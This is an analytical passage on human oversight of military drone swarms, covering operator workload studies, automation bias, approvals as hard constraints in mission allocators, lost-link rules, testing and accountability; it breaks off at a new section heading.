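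Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. The United States opposes a binding treaty and has told the expert group that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. Others fear that a broad definition would cover systems that armed forces already use lawfully, or object that human control is not a rule of existing law and that adding it would make legal duties less clear. States that oppose a treaty may still support written rules. The United States, for example, was one of seven states that submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons in 2023.

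Both camps agree that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply, so the answer depends on what a new instrument would add. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It says such weapons are already unlawful if their users cannot direct them at a specific objective or limit their effects, so this ban would largely clarify existing law. Its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would go further, because existing law makes such weapons very hard to use lawfully but does not prohibit them as a class. The ICRC would also restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. In an August working paper, it called the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

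The dispute between Sari and the ICRC weakens the claim that existing law is enough. Both apply the same treaty article, yet they disagree about whether a commander must complete her legal assessment before launch or whether part of it can, and must, happen afterwards. Engineers need an answer because it determines whether a swarm may take on new targets in flight and whether it must carry the means to verify them. States could settle this in a binding protocol or in an agreed interpretation of existing law. A treaty that asked only for an "appropriate" level of human judgement and control would leave it unresolved.

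## What one person can supervise

American policy and the proposals for meaningful human control both assume that someone understands what the drones are doing and has time to act. Whether a commander can supervise a large swarm this way depends on how often the drones need her attention and how long she spends on them each time.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2003 proposal by Olsen and Goodrich. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it.

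$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each drone can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others before returning to the first, so the fan-out is five drones per operator.

That figure is optimistic because it holds only if the drones need attention one at a time. If all five need it at once, the last one waits two minutes. If the two times vary at random around the same averages (following an exponential distribution), each drone waits about 37 seconds on average, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time.

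Interruptions further reduce the number of drones one person can supervise. An operator who has been busy with drone 4 needs time to recall what drone 1 was doing. If that takes ten seconds, the interaction time rises to 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to four. During a two-minute call from headquarters, every drone's neglect time runs out.

Drones that depend on each other take more attention than the same number of independent ones. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two robots pushing the corners of a box, where the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. If correcting one drone and adjusting its partner takes 60 seconds in all, the fan-out is three.

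The formula also assumes that neglect never helps. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a network of European think tanks, Verbruggen (2019) describes swarms that it can help. Repeated orders to regroup can scatter a half-scattered swarm further, so the operator may do better to wait while the drones regroup on their own. Few people find this intuitive, and operators have to judge the swarm's state well to know when to wait.

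Earlier research that Taranta and colleagues cite put the practical limit for one person at eight to twelve robots, depending on several factors. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to set a universal limit, because the number one person can supervise varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

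### Commanding groups

An operator who gives one order to a group of ten drones spends her 30 seconds on all ten. Her fan-out is still five, but that now means five groups of ten, so she can direct fifty drones. Taranta and colleagues built their system on this principle. For example, when the operator orders an "overhead scan", the software divides the area to be surveyed among several drones.

In *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022), a player drew on a touchscreen where a simulated swarm should gather and what it should avoid. Swarms of 6, 12 and 24 robots all settled into the pattern the player drew, so a larger swarm did not make the order harder to give.

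The saving disappears when individual drones need help. If each of the fifty drones gets stuck once an hour and takes 30 seconds to free, the operator needs 25 minutes of every hour to free them, but giving orders to the five groups already fills her time.

### How many plans an officer can review

When an allocator matches drones to missions, an officer's workload depends more on the number of plan changes than on the number of drones. If she receives 40 changes an hour and needs 90 seconds to review each one, reviewing them takes the whole hour. She has no time left to watch the drones, answer the radio or consider whether the missions still make sense.

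Even a somewhat lighter load causes delays. If 30 changes an hour arrive at random, each waits an average of about two and a quarter minutes before the operator starts to read it. If the drones carry out a change after thirty seconds unless she stops them, they will act on every change before she finishes reviewing it.

The operator can review fewer changes, spend less time on each, or share the work. A penalty for switching missions reduces the number of changes, but it doesn't help when drones are failing. She could also let the software act unless she objects. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) reports research in which operators performed better under this arrangement than when the software needed their consent. However, the arrangement moves operators from in the loop to on the loop, and better performance does not prove that they examined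 the decisions they let through.

### Supervising an allocator in simulation

*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments* (Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to testing people on the assignment problem itself. Its 40 participants, 26 of them computer science students, worked in pairs. One person planned the flights of six simulated drones while the other watched the camera feeds. Each pair had up to ten minutes to find 20 hidden targets in a disaster area.

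In half the runs, the planner assigned every drone by hand. In the other half, an allocator proposed the assignments and the planner could change any of them, after which the software rearranged the rest to fit. With each method, the pairs flew one run without losses and one in which three drones dropped out at unexpected times.

| Average per run | By hand | With the allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's reported workload, no drones lost | 28.9 | 35.2 |
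| Planner's reported workload, three drones lost | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| Assignments made by hand, no drones lost | 27.4 | 5.7 |
| Assignments made by hand, three drones lost | 24.5 | 4.9 |

The allocator saved the planners a lot of clicking, but the pairs did not find significantly more targets with it. It seems to have made quiet runs more demanding, perhaps because people felt they had to check it. One participant described watching the next allocation "from the corner of my eye". When drones dropped out, the planners' workload was slightly lower with the allocator, but the 1.1-point difference only weakly supports the paper's claim that the allocator makes replanning easier.

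Pairs that lost drones completed 5.9 tasks on average with the allocator and 2.6 without it. The results varied so widely that this difference was statistically significant only for the simpler tasks, flying to a single point. With each method, the run with losses always came second, and performance declined over the session, so fatigue may partly explain the apparent harm from losing drones.

Participants complained that the allocator did not account for which tasks they wanted to prioritise. Some worked around this by sending two drones to an important area, so that if one dropped out, the software would reassign its task to the other. Ramchurn and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which operators did worse when the software prompted them to replan too often.

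Some of the same researchers later built a simulator called HARIS, short for Human And Robot Interactive Swarm. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a rescue task in which software sends five drones to twelve possible casualties. The camera images sharpen as the drones approach, and a person who recognises a false alarm early can save a drone the rest of its journey. The researchers expect people to improve on the swarm's results but report no participants' scores.

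The scoring rule would also reward haste. It multiplies the number of judgements per minute by the share that are correct. A person who guesses at twelve images a minute and gets half right scores 6, the same as a person who judges six images a minute without a mistake.

Hunt and colleagues (2026) used HARIS to test how people cope when a swarm grows or shrinks. In two online experiments, 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

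Participants tended to report at least the usual workload for the new swarm size after a small drop in the number of drones, and at most the usual workload after a small increase. A commander who has just lost two drones may therefore feel no immediate relief from having fewer to watch. When the number changed by eight or more, this workload pattern disappeared, but participants' accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. The participants had no missions to assign, though, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring.

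### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest trials took place in OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms for fighting in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied one of the programme's two main teams during its final exercise, in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On most of the main test days the team had 81 to 93 real air and ground robots, plus 30 or more simulated ones.

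The commander wore a virtual reality headset showing a model of the town and gave orders such as to survey a building. The commander could pick the robots for each order or leave the choice to an allocator called the dispatcher, which searched for nearby robots with the right equipment.

The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 per cent, met that threshold.

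This average includes some much worse periods. On the day that important visitors came to watch, 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest overload, of over four minutes, came the next day, when the team was struggling with its radio network and had restarted the system with just 30 simulated robots. About half an hour later, the same commander was directing more than 100 simulated robots, mostly without overload. At least on that day, technical trouble mattered more than the number of robots. (Stress may have pushed some scores up, because it also raises the heart rate.)

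One commander felt "red lined" when the dispatcher could not be trusted to keep real and simulated robots separate. It was assigning both to the same orders, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones. A hard constraint barring the dispatcher from using real robots would have removed much of that work.

The study has several weaknesses:

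- It had only two commanders. Both had helped to develop the system since 2017 and spent several hours a week using it.
- The eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job.
- It measured workload and not the quality of the commanders' decisions.
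- The robots recognised people and objects by reading printed tags, so nobody had to judge from a blurred image whether a vehicle was military.

Adams was more cautious in the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, where she called the work a first step towards getting more data, not a final solution.

### The people behind the operator

Taranta and colleagues, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, led the other OFFSET team. They report that one user controlled 174 robots in the same exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That ratio leaves out the rest of the human team, which had five roles:

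- The swarm commander sets the objectives and makes the mission plan but does not give the swarm orders directly.
- The swarm operator turns the plan into orders, watches the swarm and reports to the commander.
- The health engineer monitors the network and fixes faulty robots remotely.
- The field operations officer organises launches, recovery, maintenance and safety.
- Field support staff collect the robots and prepare them to go out again.

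The team settled on this division of roles over five large field experiments, and each role is roughly what one person could handle without overload. Even without counting the people in the field, three people for 174 robots is 58 robots each. Taranta and colleagues expect armed forces to need fewer field staff as the technology matures.

The commanders in Adams and colleagues' study also had help. Other team members changed batteries and watched for danger, and one was responsible for choosing which plans and orders to issue. Neither study therefore tested whether one person could choose the missions, direct the swarm and deal with its faults alone. In a real operation, the person who decides what a swarm should do may not be the person at the controls, which matters when a court asks who planned an attack.

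### Automation bias and displayed confidence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking. Ramchurn and colleagues cite a warning from 1997 research that operators who don't understand an algorithm's limits will probably accept most of its suggestions, even wrong ones. They therefore told participants roughly how the allocator worked and that its plans might differ from their own.

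Participants then made about five assignments by hand per run. We cannot tell from this whether they trusted the allocator too much, because the researchers did not plant bad plans and count how many the participants caught. The HARIS and OFFSET studies did not include such a test either.

Even a careful reviewer can drift towards accepting everything. Suppose 5 plans in every 100 are bad, and an officer catches 4 of them but also rejects a tenth of the good ones. She then rejects 13 or 14 plans in every 100, of which 9 or 10 were fine. If her colleagues point out each good plan she rejects, she will probably reject fewer plans and so accept more of the bad ones.

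Reducing an operator's workload can also weaken supervision. Ramchurn and colleagues cite a study in which operators had less to do when robots divided the work among themselves, but also neglected the robots. In their own experiment, planners with an allocator spent more time helping to label targets on the camera screen, and so looked away from the plan. Some of the camera operators found their job boring. Verbruggen warns of both boredom and overload, and of people trusting machines too little or too much.

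Experiments that vary the explanations or confidence figures shown to people who approve swarm plans are hard to find. Ramchurn and colleagues gave every participant the same explanation of the allocator, so their results cannot show whether the explanation helped. In interviews, participants could describe in general terms how the allocator chose routes and what it overlooked. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they would notice a particular mistake.

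An officer who relies on the percentage chance of success shown on her screen will tend to be overconfident, because the allocator tends to pick drones whose chances the staff have overestimated. This effect is called the optimiser's curse, and designers would have to correct for it before displaying the figure.

### Whether large swarms are manageable

The two OFFSET teams argue that one person can direct a large swarm with good tools. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports a similar experience from a team in an underground exploration contest that allowed only one human supervisor. The team first designed its robots to need very little human help, but gave the supervisor more control after finding that the robots sometimes reported objects wrongly. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, but seemingly small improvements to the system reduced it drastically.

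Verbruggen doubts that people can keep enough control over large swarms. Operators need to know what is happening and what is likely to happen next, which is called situation awareness. This gets harder with every added drone because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the swarm. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. In an emergency, an operator who has only been supervising needs time to understand the problem before taking over. Limited radio capacity and delays can also give the operator an outdated picture and make orders arrive too late. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks with time-critical decisions, including many military tasks.

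Her paper appeared before the OFFSET results and relies heavily on simulations and laboratory work. She also expected operational military swarms to be decades away, but small ones are already in use. However, her most serious concerns are about decentralised swarms, especially those whose behaviour emerges from drones reacting to their neighbours. The robots that Adams and colleagues studied mostly followed prepared plans and orders from a central dispatcher, so their success does not resolve those concerns.

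The exercise supports Verbruggen on lost links. Faults in the team's own mobile network disrupted the first hour and a half of one shift, and the next day both commanders lost contact with their robots. An enemy could make such failures more frequent. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, cites the exercise as evidence that one person could supervise 100 robots but was repeatedly overloaded.

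The evidence supports a limited version of the optimistic view, that one trained person can direct about a hundred robots if most orders go to groups, the network keeps working, the allocator is reliable and other people share the work. Verbruggen's doubts apply when any of these conditions fails, and a commander most needs to step in at those same times.

### From exercises to combat

Most of these findings come from search and rescue or simulation, and there is hardly any public data on people supervising swarms in combat. OFFSET came closest to combat conditions, but its "hostiles" were tags that disabled robots by radio signal. The commanders worked long days in the cold, which is realistic, but nobody was trying to kill or deceive them. In the reported case from Ukraine, an operator supervised three drones, which is far too few to test the claims about supervising a hundred.

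Group orders also save less time when a mission involves force. One order can send fifty drones to survey a town, but if Sari is right that each object must be verified separately, an officer cannot verify fifty targets with one decision. An officer who needs five minutes for each target can verify at most twelve an hour, whether she has ten drones or a hundred.

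## Where human decisions enter the allocation

If an officer can verify at most twelve targets an hour, she may reach that limit while drones are still available, so it matters a great deal when she makes each decision. Some decisions are best made hours before take-off, and others have to wait until a drone has a particular object in view.

| Stage | What people decide | What the allocator does |
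|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | Permitted missions, weights, hard constraints, area, duration, data sources | Looks for plans only within these limits |
| Planning | Which plan to adopt and which missions to approve | Computes plans, shows how they differ, and waits |
| Execution | Material changes, withdrawals and stops | Makes minor changes and reports them |
| Afterwards | Whether the decisions were sound and what to change | Supplies the stored inputs and plans |

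### Before the operation

*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that users of autonomous weapons should be able to limit the duration, the area and the types of target. The limits should be tight enough for users to predict the effects of an attack, and users should be able to explain those effects afterwards. They need to know what could trigger the use of force and who is in the area, but they don't need to know every detail of the software, just as a driver doesn't need to understand the engine.

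The way people enter limits affects how carefully they think about them. Verbruggen compares two American air-defence systems, the naval Aegis and the land-based Patriot. Aegis commanders write specific rules for each new mission, while Patriot operators choose from several modes programmed in advance. On one view, Aegis therefore reflects the commander's intent and Patriot that of its designers. Kayser and Pletsch think that setting new limits for each mission makes users consider which limits the mission needs. An allocator's set-up screen should therefore leave the area and end time blank instead of filling in values from an earlier mission.

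Data sources need approval too. A ban on flying over a town protects only the streets on the allocator's map. If the map is out of date, a plan that sends a drone over newer houses can still meet every constraint. The staff should approve the map together with the ban, and set a maximum age for weather reports and position signals. They also need to check where measurements are taken. For example, the Melbourne light-show crew had wind readings within the limit, but had taken them on the ground.

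Kayser and Pletsch point out that "the user" is several people, including intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators. The plan should name the person who set each weight and constraint, and who may change it during the operation. For example, a staff officer might be free to raise the weight of a road survey, while only the commander can lift the ban on flying over the town.

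### Comparing plans

A commander who sees only one plan and an "accept" button has little to judge it by. In the three-drone example, the plan worth 16.4 points looks fine by itself. If the software also shows her the plan worth 15.0, she can see that the higher-scoring plan lowers the chance of finding the patrol by ten percentage points and raises radio reliability by forty. The software should show the difference in those terms, because a gap of 1.4 points means little to anyone who didn't set the weights.

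The commander also needs to know which missions a plan leaves out and how much each hard constraint worsens the plan's score. The software can calculate this by solving the problem again without the constraint. If the ban on flying over the town worsens the score by 1.4 points, she can decide openly whether to keep it. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want highly autonomous systems to show the reasons for their decisions and a measure of confidence in them. Confidence figures help only if somebody has checked them against results.

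### Approval as a hard constraint

A commander's approval should determine what the allocator is able to do. Let $a_j$ be 1 while a named person's valid approval of mission j is in force, and 0 at all other times. (The arrival times written with the same letter earlier are unrelated.) Each approval covers a stated target, place and period. For a mission without force, the "target" is simply whatever the drone is to survey, search or serve. The constraint is

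$$x_{ij} \le a_j \text{ for every drone } i \text{ and every mission } j.$$

If $a_j$ is 0, every $x_{ij}$ for that mission must be 0, so no drone can take it. If $a_j$ is 1, the allocator may assign the mission but does not have to.

Suppose the commander has approved the search and the relay but not the road survey. The original rule that every mission gets exactly one drone would make the problem unsolvable, so the planner instead allows each mission at most one drone and each drone at most one mission. The best plan sends B to search and A to relay, for 12.8 points, and leaves C on the ground. The missing approval lowers the score by 3.6 points, and C would stay on the ground even if somebody raised the survey's weight from 4 to 4,000.

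A penalty for flying unapproved missions would not give the same protection, because the optimiser could still assign an unapproved mission if its weight were high enough, as with the flight over the town. An officer who raised the survey's weight could unknowingly authorise the flight.

The allocator must be able to read $a_j$ but not set it. If $a_j$ were a variable to optimise, the allocator could set it to 1 for any mission that raised the score.

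Enforcing the rule outside the allocator as well is safer. In *GURU*, a system for automating engineering and space operations, a separate rules engine checks every consequential action before it happens and can veto it, and no gain elsewhere can outweigh the veto. The evidence for the system comes from its developers, but their reasoning applies here too. A checker that shares the allocator's code may share its mistakes. Each drone could carry a small program that checks for the approval before starting a mission, whatever the plan contains.

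For missions involving force, one approval per mission may be too broad, because the choice of drone can change the danger to civilians. The planner can instead use a separate approval $a_{ij}$ for each pairing of drone i with mission j, so that replacing the drone requires a new decision. This is practical for a few missions, but twenty drones and thirty surveys would need 600 approvals.

The stated target also has to be specific. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a particular formation of vehicles as a specific target group, but not a general class of vehicles or a particular model. Under that definition, a person who approves "all vehicles of this type in the valley" has not selected a target.

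### The Munich helicopter concept

Mendes Pedro and Schulte, at the Bundeswehr University Munich, describe a design in which a helicopter pilot, who also has to fly the aircraft, makes two decisions. The pilot first selects a task from a short menu and can keep some drones out of the automated plan. The software then chooses the drones, divides the work among them and sets details such as their speed. Finally, the pilot can accept the plan, decline it or make small changes.

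If the task involves force, the pilot must accept the plan, personally confirm that each target is a threat, and later confirm the result. Reconnaissance needs far fewer inputs, because the pilot chooses only the goal and the place and has no target to confirm. It is therefore better to treat flying to an area and using force there as two missions, each with its own approval.

At the time of the paper, the pilot had to select each target, observe it with a sensor and classify it by hand. Under the new design, the sensors would point at each target automatically while the drones are on their way, and the pilot would press a "confirm target" button. This saves time and leaves the decision with the pilot, who makes it late enough to have recent information. But the software would have chosen both the object and the view, and the pilot could easily press the button without looking closely. An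 equally prominent reject button and a camera that the pilot can steer would help.

Confirming a threat also answers only part of the legal question. The pilot still needs to know who is near the target, and the concept has no separate step for judging harm to civilians.

The software proposes one plan at a time, so the pilot does not see what other plans would offer. A busy pilot may not be able to handle more than one, but Mendes Pedro and Schulte cite research in which more information about a system increased trust without significantly increasing workload. Showing a second plan might therefore be feasible, though increased trust is not evidence that the pilot would judge the plans well.

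In 2025, German Army pilots had not yet evaluated the concept in a simulator. An evaluation that measured only speed and workload would probably favour the "confirm" button. The evaluation should also include objects that pilots ought to reject, and count how often they reject them.

### Expiry and withdrawal

An approval has to end, so $a_j$ should return to 0 when the approval expires, when somebody withdraws it, or when the facts behind it no longer hold.

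A drone with a working clock can stop by itself when its approval expires, but if someone withdraws the approval early, the drone has to receive a message before it will stop. If it loses contact with two hours of approval left, it could act on a withdrawn approval for up to two hours. With ten minutes left, it could do so for at most ten minutes, but an eleven-minute radio failure would also interrupt a survey whose approval nobody had withdrawn.

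Short approvals also use up people's time. Twelve missions with ten-minute approvals need 72 renewals an hour. At 90 seconds each, those take 108 minutes of work every hour, which is more than one officer can do. With hour-long approvals, the same missions need only 18 minutes. It makes sense to give surveys and relays long approvals and to keep short ones for missions in which a mistake could hurt someone.

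The allocator must schedule each task to finish before its approval expires. If an approval ends at 10:30, the flight takes 15 minutes and the survey takes 20, the drone has to leave by 9:55. If it left at 10:10, the approval would still be valid at take-off but would expire five minutes into the survey.

Withdrawing an approval should be easier than granting one. Only a person with the right authority can set $a_j$ to 1, but a camera operator who sees children on the road should be able to set it to 0 at once. Designers then have to define, for each mission, what a drone does when approval is withdrawn. A survey drone can return to base, but if a relay drone does so, the other drones may lose contact, so they need another link or instructions to return first.

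The third reason for ending an approval, a change in the facts, is the hardest to program. In a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes tying each permission to the evidence that justified it, such as the sensor data and the software version. If the evidence gets worse, the system should lose the permission immediately. The system should regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed the evidence, or an operator has approved again.

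Oktenli wants a delay only when a permission returns. Without one, the permission could switch on and off as a signal fluctuates around a threshold, and an enemy could exploit this by jamming in short bursts. A switching penalty prevents similar flickering in plans, but it delays changes in both directions. Oktenli leaves the length of his delay open, because a short-range defensive system and a weapon used near civilians need different rules.

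### Keeping reconnaissance from turning into an attack

Suppose a drone is approved to survey a road and its camera detects a vehicle. Software that generates missions from sensor data could add the vehicle to the list as a possible target. The allocator then looks for a suitable drone, and the nearest is the one already there. If the new entry inherits the survey's approval, or the software treats it as an update to the survey, the reconnaissance mission becomes an attack without anyone deciding that it should, even though each step looks like ordinary replanning.

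Three rules prevent this:

- Every new mission starts with $a_j$ at 0, wherever it came from.
- The type of mission is part of the approval. Software may change the route of a survey, but a change from observing to using force always creates a new mission.
- A person who approves the new mission must see the evidence for it, including who else is nearby, and not just a notice that the plan has changed.

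Unarmed drones add a physical safeguard, since no software error can make one fire. Their pictures can still lead to an attack by another drone, so the first rule has to apply across the whole swarm.

The same drift can happen more slowly to an entire system. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns against letting a system for finding and ranking casualties quietly become a surveillance or targeting system. Data and categories move easily between uses, and software that identifies vulnerable people could also pick out easy targets. He therefore wants developers to build limits on what a system can be used for into it from the start. Similarly, for autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ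 so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

### Changes that need fresh approval

A swarm that asked permission for every change would overwhelm its commander, and one that never asked would make her first approval meaningless. A change is material if it could alter the reasons for which she said yes. People have to turn that principle into rules before take-off, because the allocator can only compare listed items. The rules might look like this:

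| Change | Mission without force | Mission involving force |
|---|---|---|
| A similar drone takes over | Go ahead and report | Ask again, since the danger to civilians may change |
| The route changes within the approved area | Go ahead if every limit still holds | Ask again if the timing or expected harm changes |
| The drone would leave the approved area or run past the end time | Ask again | Stop and ask again |
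| A sensor report suggests a new mission | Ask, unless the commander has approved this kind in advance | Always ask |
| The object has moved, or a drone has lost sight of it | Search again within the approved area | Stop, identify it again and ask again |
| The plan drops the relay that carries the commander's orders | Ask first, or follow the lost-link rules | Stop |

The software should compare each new plan with the version that the commander approved, because small changes add up. Suppose a search area can shift by up to 300 metres without approval. If each replanning moves the area by 200 metres and the software compares it only with the previous plan, the area can move two kilometres in ten steps without the commander being asked to approve the change.

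Designers also have to decide what a drone does while it waits for an answer. On most missions that don't involve force, it can carry on with the last approved version of the mission. If that version has become impossible, the drone needs somewhere safe to wait and enough battery to wait there. A new mission involving force should not start just because nobody answered.

Changing the rules themselves should be harder still. If the commander is getting too many questions, she may be tempted to raise the threshold from 300 metres to 3,000 during the operation. She may have good reason to, but the change affects every later decision, so a second officer should have to agree to it.

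### When the link fails

Once the link has failed, the drones can follow only the rules that the commander or another authorised person set beforehand. For the missing patrol, those rules might be:

- Searches and surveys continue until the approval expires or the battery reaches its reserve.
- Relay drones stay in place, because they may restore the link.
- Drones may take over each other's searches and surveys within the approved area.
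- New kinds of mission wait until a person can approve them.
- Missions involving force stop, unless the commander has approved that particular mission for completion without a link.
- No drone selects a new target or changes an existing one.

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive had a specific rule for this situation. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version drops this clause, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies much the same limit. It also has a more general rule that covers autonomous weapons too. If a system cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator.

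Either version might still allow an attack on an object that an operator selected before the link failed. A commander should usually be stricter, because with the link down nobody can call off the attack if a bus arrives. An exception is easier to defend for an isolated military object that a person has just verified than for one beside a busy road.

The drones must also be able to detect a lost link. Radio contact can fail in one direction, so the commander may still get pictures from a drone that can no longer receive her orders. If the drone counts its own successful transmissions as contact, it will keep operating as if she could still stop it. It should measure the time since it last received a valid message from her, and her screen should show which drones have confirmed her latest order.

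When the link returns, the drones should first report what they have done and what has changed, and receive any withdrawals of approval they missed. The commander then renews the approvals that still make sense, and the drones resume only those missions. Renewing approval for a survey may take a few seconds, but a mission involving force needs fresh verification.

Such rules could encourage an enemy to jam the swarm continuously and so create a safe area. In the Modern War Institute commentary, Oktenli accepts that jamming will reduce what a weapon may do, but argues that letting it keep full permissions when its evidence is poor does not defeat the jamming. He proposes deciding in advance what a weapon can still do when jammed. It might lose permission to engage but continue to navigate, observe and relay data. He would also keep some kinds of target eligible for attack if several independent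 onboard sensors agree. That exception is riskier than the rest of his proposal because sensors that agree on what an object is may still fail to detect people beside it.

### Testing the allocator with its operators

An allocator and an officer can each do well in separate tests and still fail together. An officer who usually catches four bad plans in five may catch none if they come from an outdated map that she also uses. A useful test therefore gives the team bad inputs and watches both the software and the people. The inputs could include:

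- a position report that is ten minutes old but has a current time stamp
- a weight with an extra zero
- a map without the town's newest district
- an approval that expired a second ago, or one from a person without authority
- a drone that returns from a radio shadow and still holds a withdrawn approval.

The software should reject the last two kinds of input every time. The others may pass its checks, so the testers also need to find out whether the officer notices them, how long she takes, and whether she can still stop the mission.

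It takes many trials to show that people rarely miss a bad plan. If officers catch all 20 bad plans in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show that it is below 1 per cent, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. The test should also include long periods without bad plans, because an officer who expects one every few minutes will check more carefully than she would in a real operation.

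The Department of Defense requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, including analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement, and screens must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. In his Modern War Institute commentary, Oktenli adds that testers should plot what the system has permission to do, moment by moment, during jamming and deception, to see whether permissions end at the right point and whether they return too early.

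Swarms are especially hard to test. Verbruggen explains that engineers can check each drone against its specification, but this does not prove how the group will behave. When she wrote in 2019, most tests took place in simulations or controlled laboratories, without the disturbances that cause much of the unpredictability. Errors were also difficult to reproduce.

The approval rule avoids part of this difficulty because each drone can follow it independently. Testers can give one drone millions of random plans and check that it never starts a mission while $a_j$ is 0. If a drone's copy of the approvals is correct, the rule holds for that drone whatever the rest of the swarm does.

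### Records and responsibility

After an operation, people need to establish what happened, learn from it and decide whether anyone acted wrongly. Besides flight paths, the records should contain each version of the mission list, weights, constraints and input data, with the name of whoever made each change. They should also include the plans the software offered, what the officer saw on the screen, when she approved or refused, which messages arrived, and which version of the software was running.

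Longo wants systems to record the reasons available to people at the time, as well as the outcome. If an officer approved a survey because her map showed empty fields, investigators should judge her by that map rather than by houses found later. He also describes tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered an entry. Copies of the approvals should stay on the ground, since a drone's record may be lost with it.

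Responsibility should match the authority and ability that each person had. Longo gives an example of how an organisation could divide it:

| Role | Main responsibility | What investigators can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Showing uncertainty faithfully | Design reviews and test results |
| Operator | Monitoring the swarm and deciding when to intervene | Mission logs and records of interventions |
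| Mission commander | Setting lawful goals and acceptable risks, and authorising deployment | Authorisations and debriefings |
| Organisation | Training people, assigning roles and reviewing performance | Procedures, audits and reviews |

An allocator needs at least one more row, for the staff who set the weights and approve the data. When the relay was dropped, the operator may have had seconds to react to the new plan. Earlier, a staff officer had set the relay's weight too low, the commander had not made the relay a hard constraint, and the engineers had built no warning. If only the final approval were on file, investigators would probably blame the operator. Longo calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for the person nearest the system, who absorbs the blame for failures elsewhere. Verbruggen asks whether it is just to hold operators accountable for a swarm they struggle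 to control.

Longo also separates three reasons people fail: they are overloaded or lack the skill, they knowingly break a rule, or they reasonably disagree about what the rule should be. Discipline suits only deliberate violations. An overloaded officer needs fewer missions or more help, and a reasonable disagreement may mean the rule should change. Officers who expect punishment for every mistake also have a reason to write less down.

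### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human approval argue that people will accept whatever the screen shows. Longo cites Green's warning that requiring a human in the loop can encourage such rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff. The critics are right that $a_j = 1$ proves only that somebody approved the mission, not that they understood it. A record with that person's name on it could also make poor supervision look better than it was.

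Requiring an officer's approval, even if it is given carelessly, prevents a mission from starting when the officer is absent, asleep or out of contact. Effective oversight requires more. Longo, citing work by Sterz and colleagues, reports that the person needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control, and suitable intentions. A commander can check the first two fairly easily. Approval is a formality by design if refusing a plan brings a reprimand or the screen does not show the evidence.

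The planner can also keep the number of approvals within human limits. Let $r_j$ be the minutes that somebody needs to review mission j, and R the reviewing time available in the period. Then

$$\sum_j r_j \, y_j \le R$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the software puts mission j forward for approval and 0 if it does not. If each review takes five minutes and two officers have 30 minutes each, the software can put forward twelve missions in that hour. The others wait, even if drones are free. The commander should decide which go first, because a choice made by the weights alone could hide an important mission from her.

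Supervisors can also look for signs of rubber-stamping. An officer who approves forty plans in four seconds each has probably not read them. But a long review doesn't prove that the officer was careful, so planting bad plans remains the better test. The division of work between people and software may also matter. Longo reports experiments on ranking casualties, which suggest that people stay more engaged and follow ethical rules better when software advises them or takes over particular tasks than when it does the ranking itself. The setting is medical, so the result may not carry over to officers under fire.

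If people still approve nearly every planted bad plan after training and a better screen, the organisation should conclude that their approval does not work as a safeguard. It then has to run fewer missions, restrict what they can do, or stop using the system for force.

### When waiting has a price

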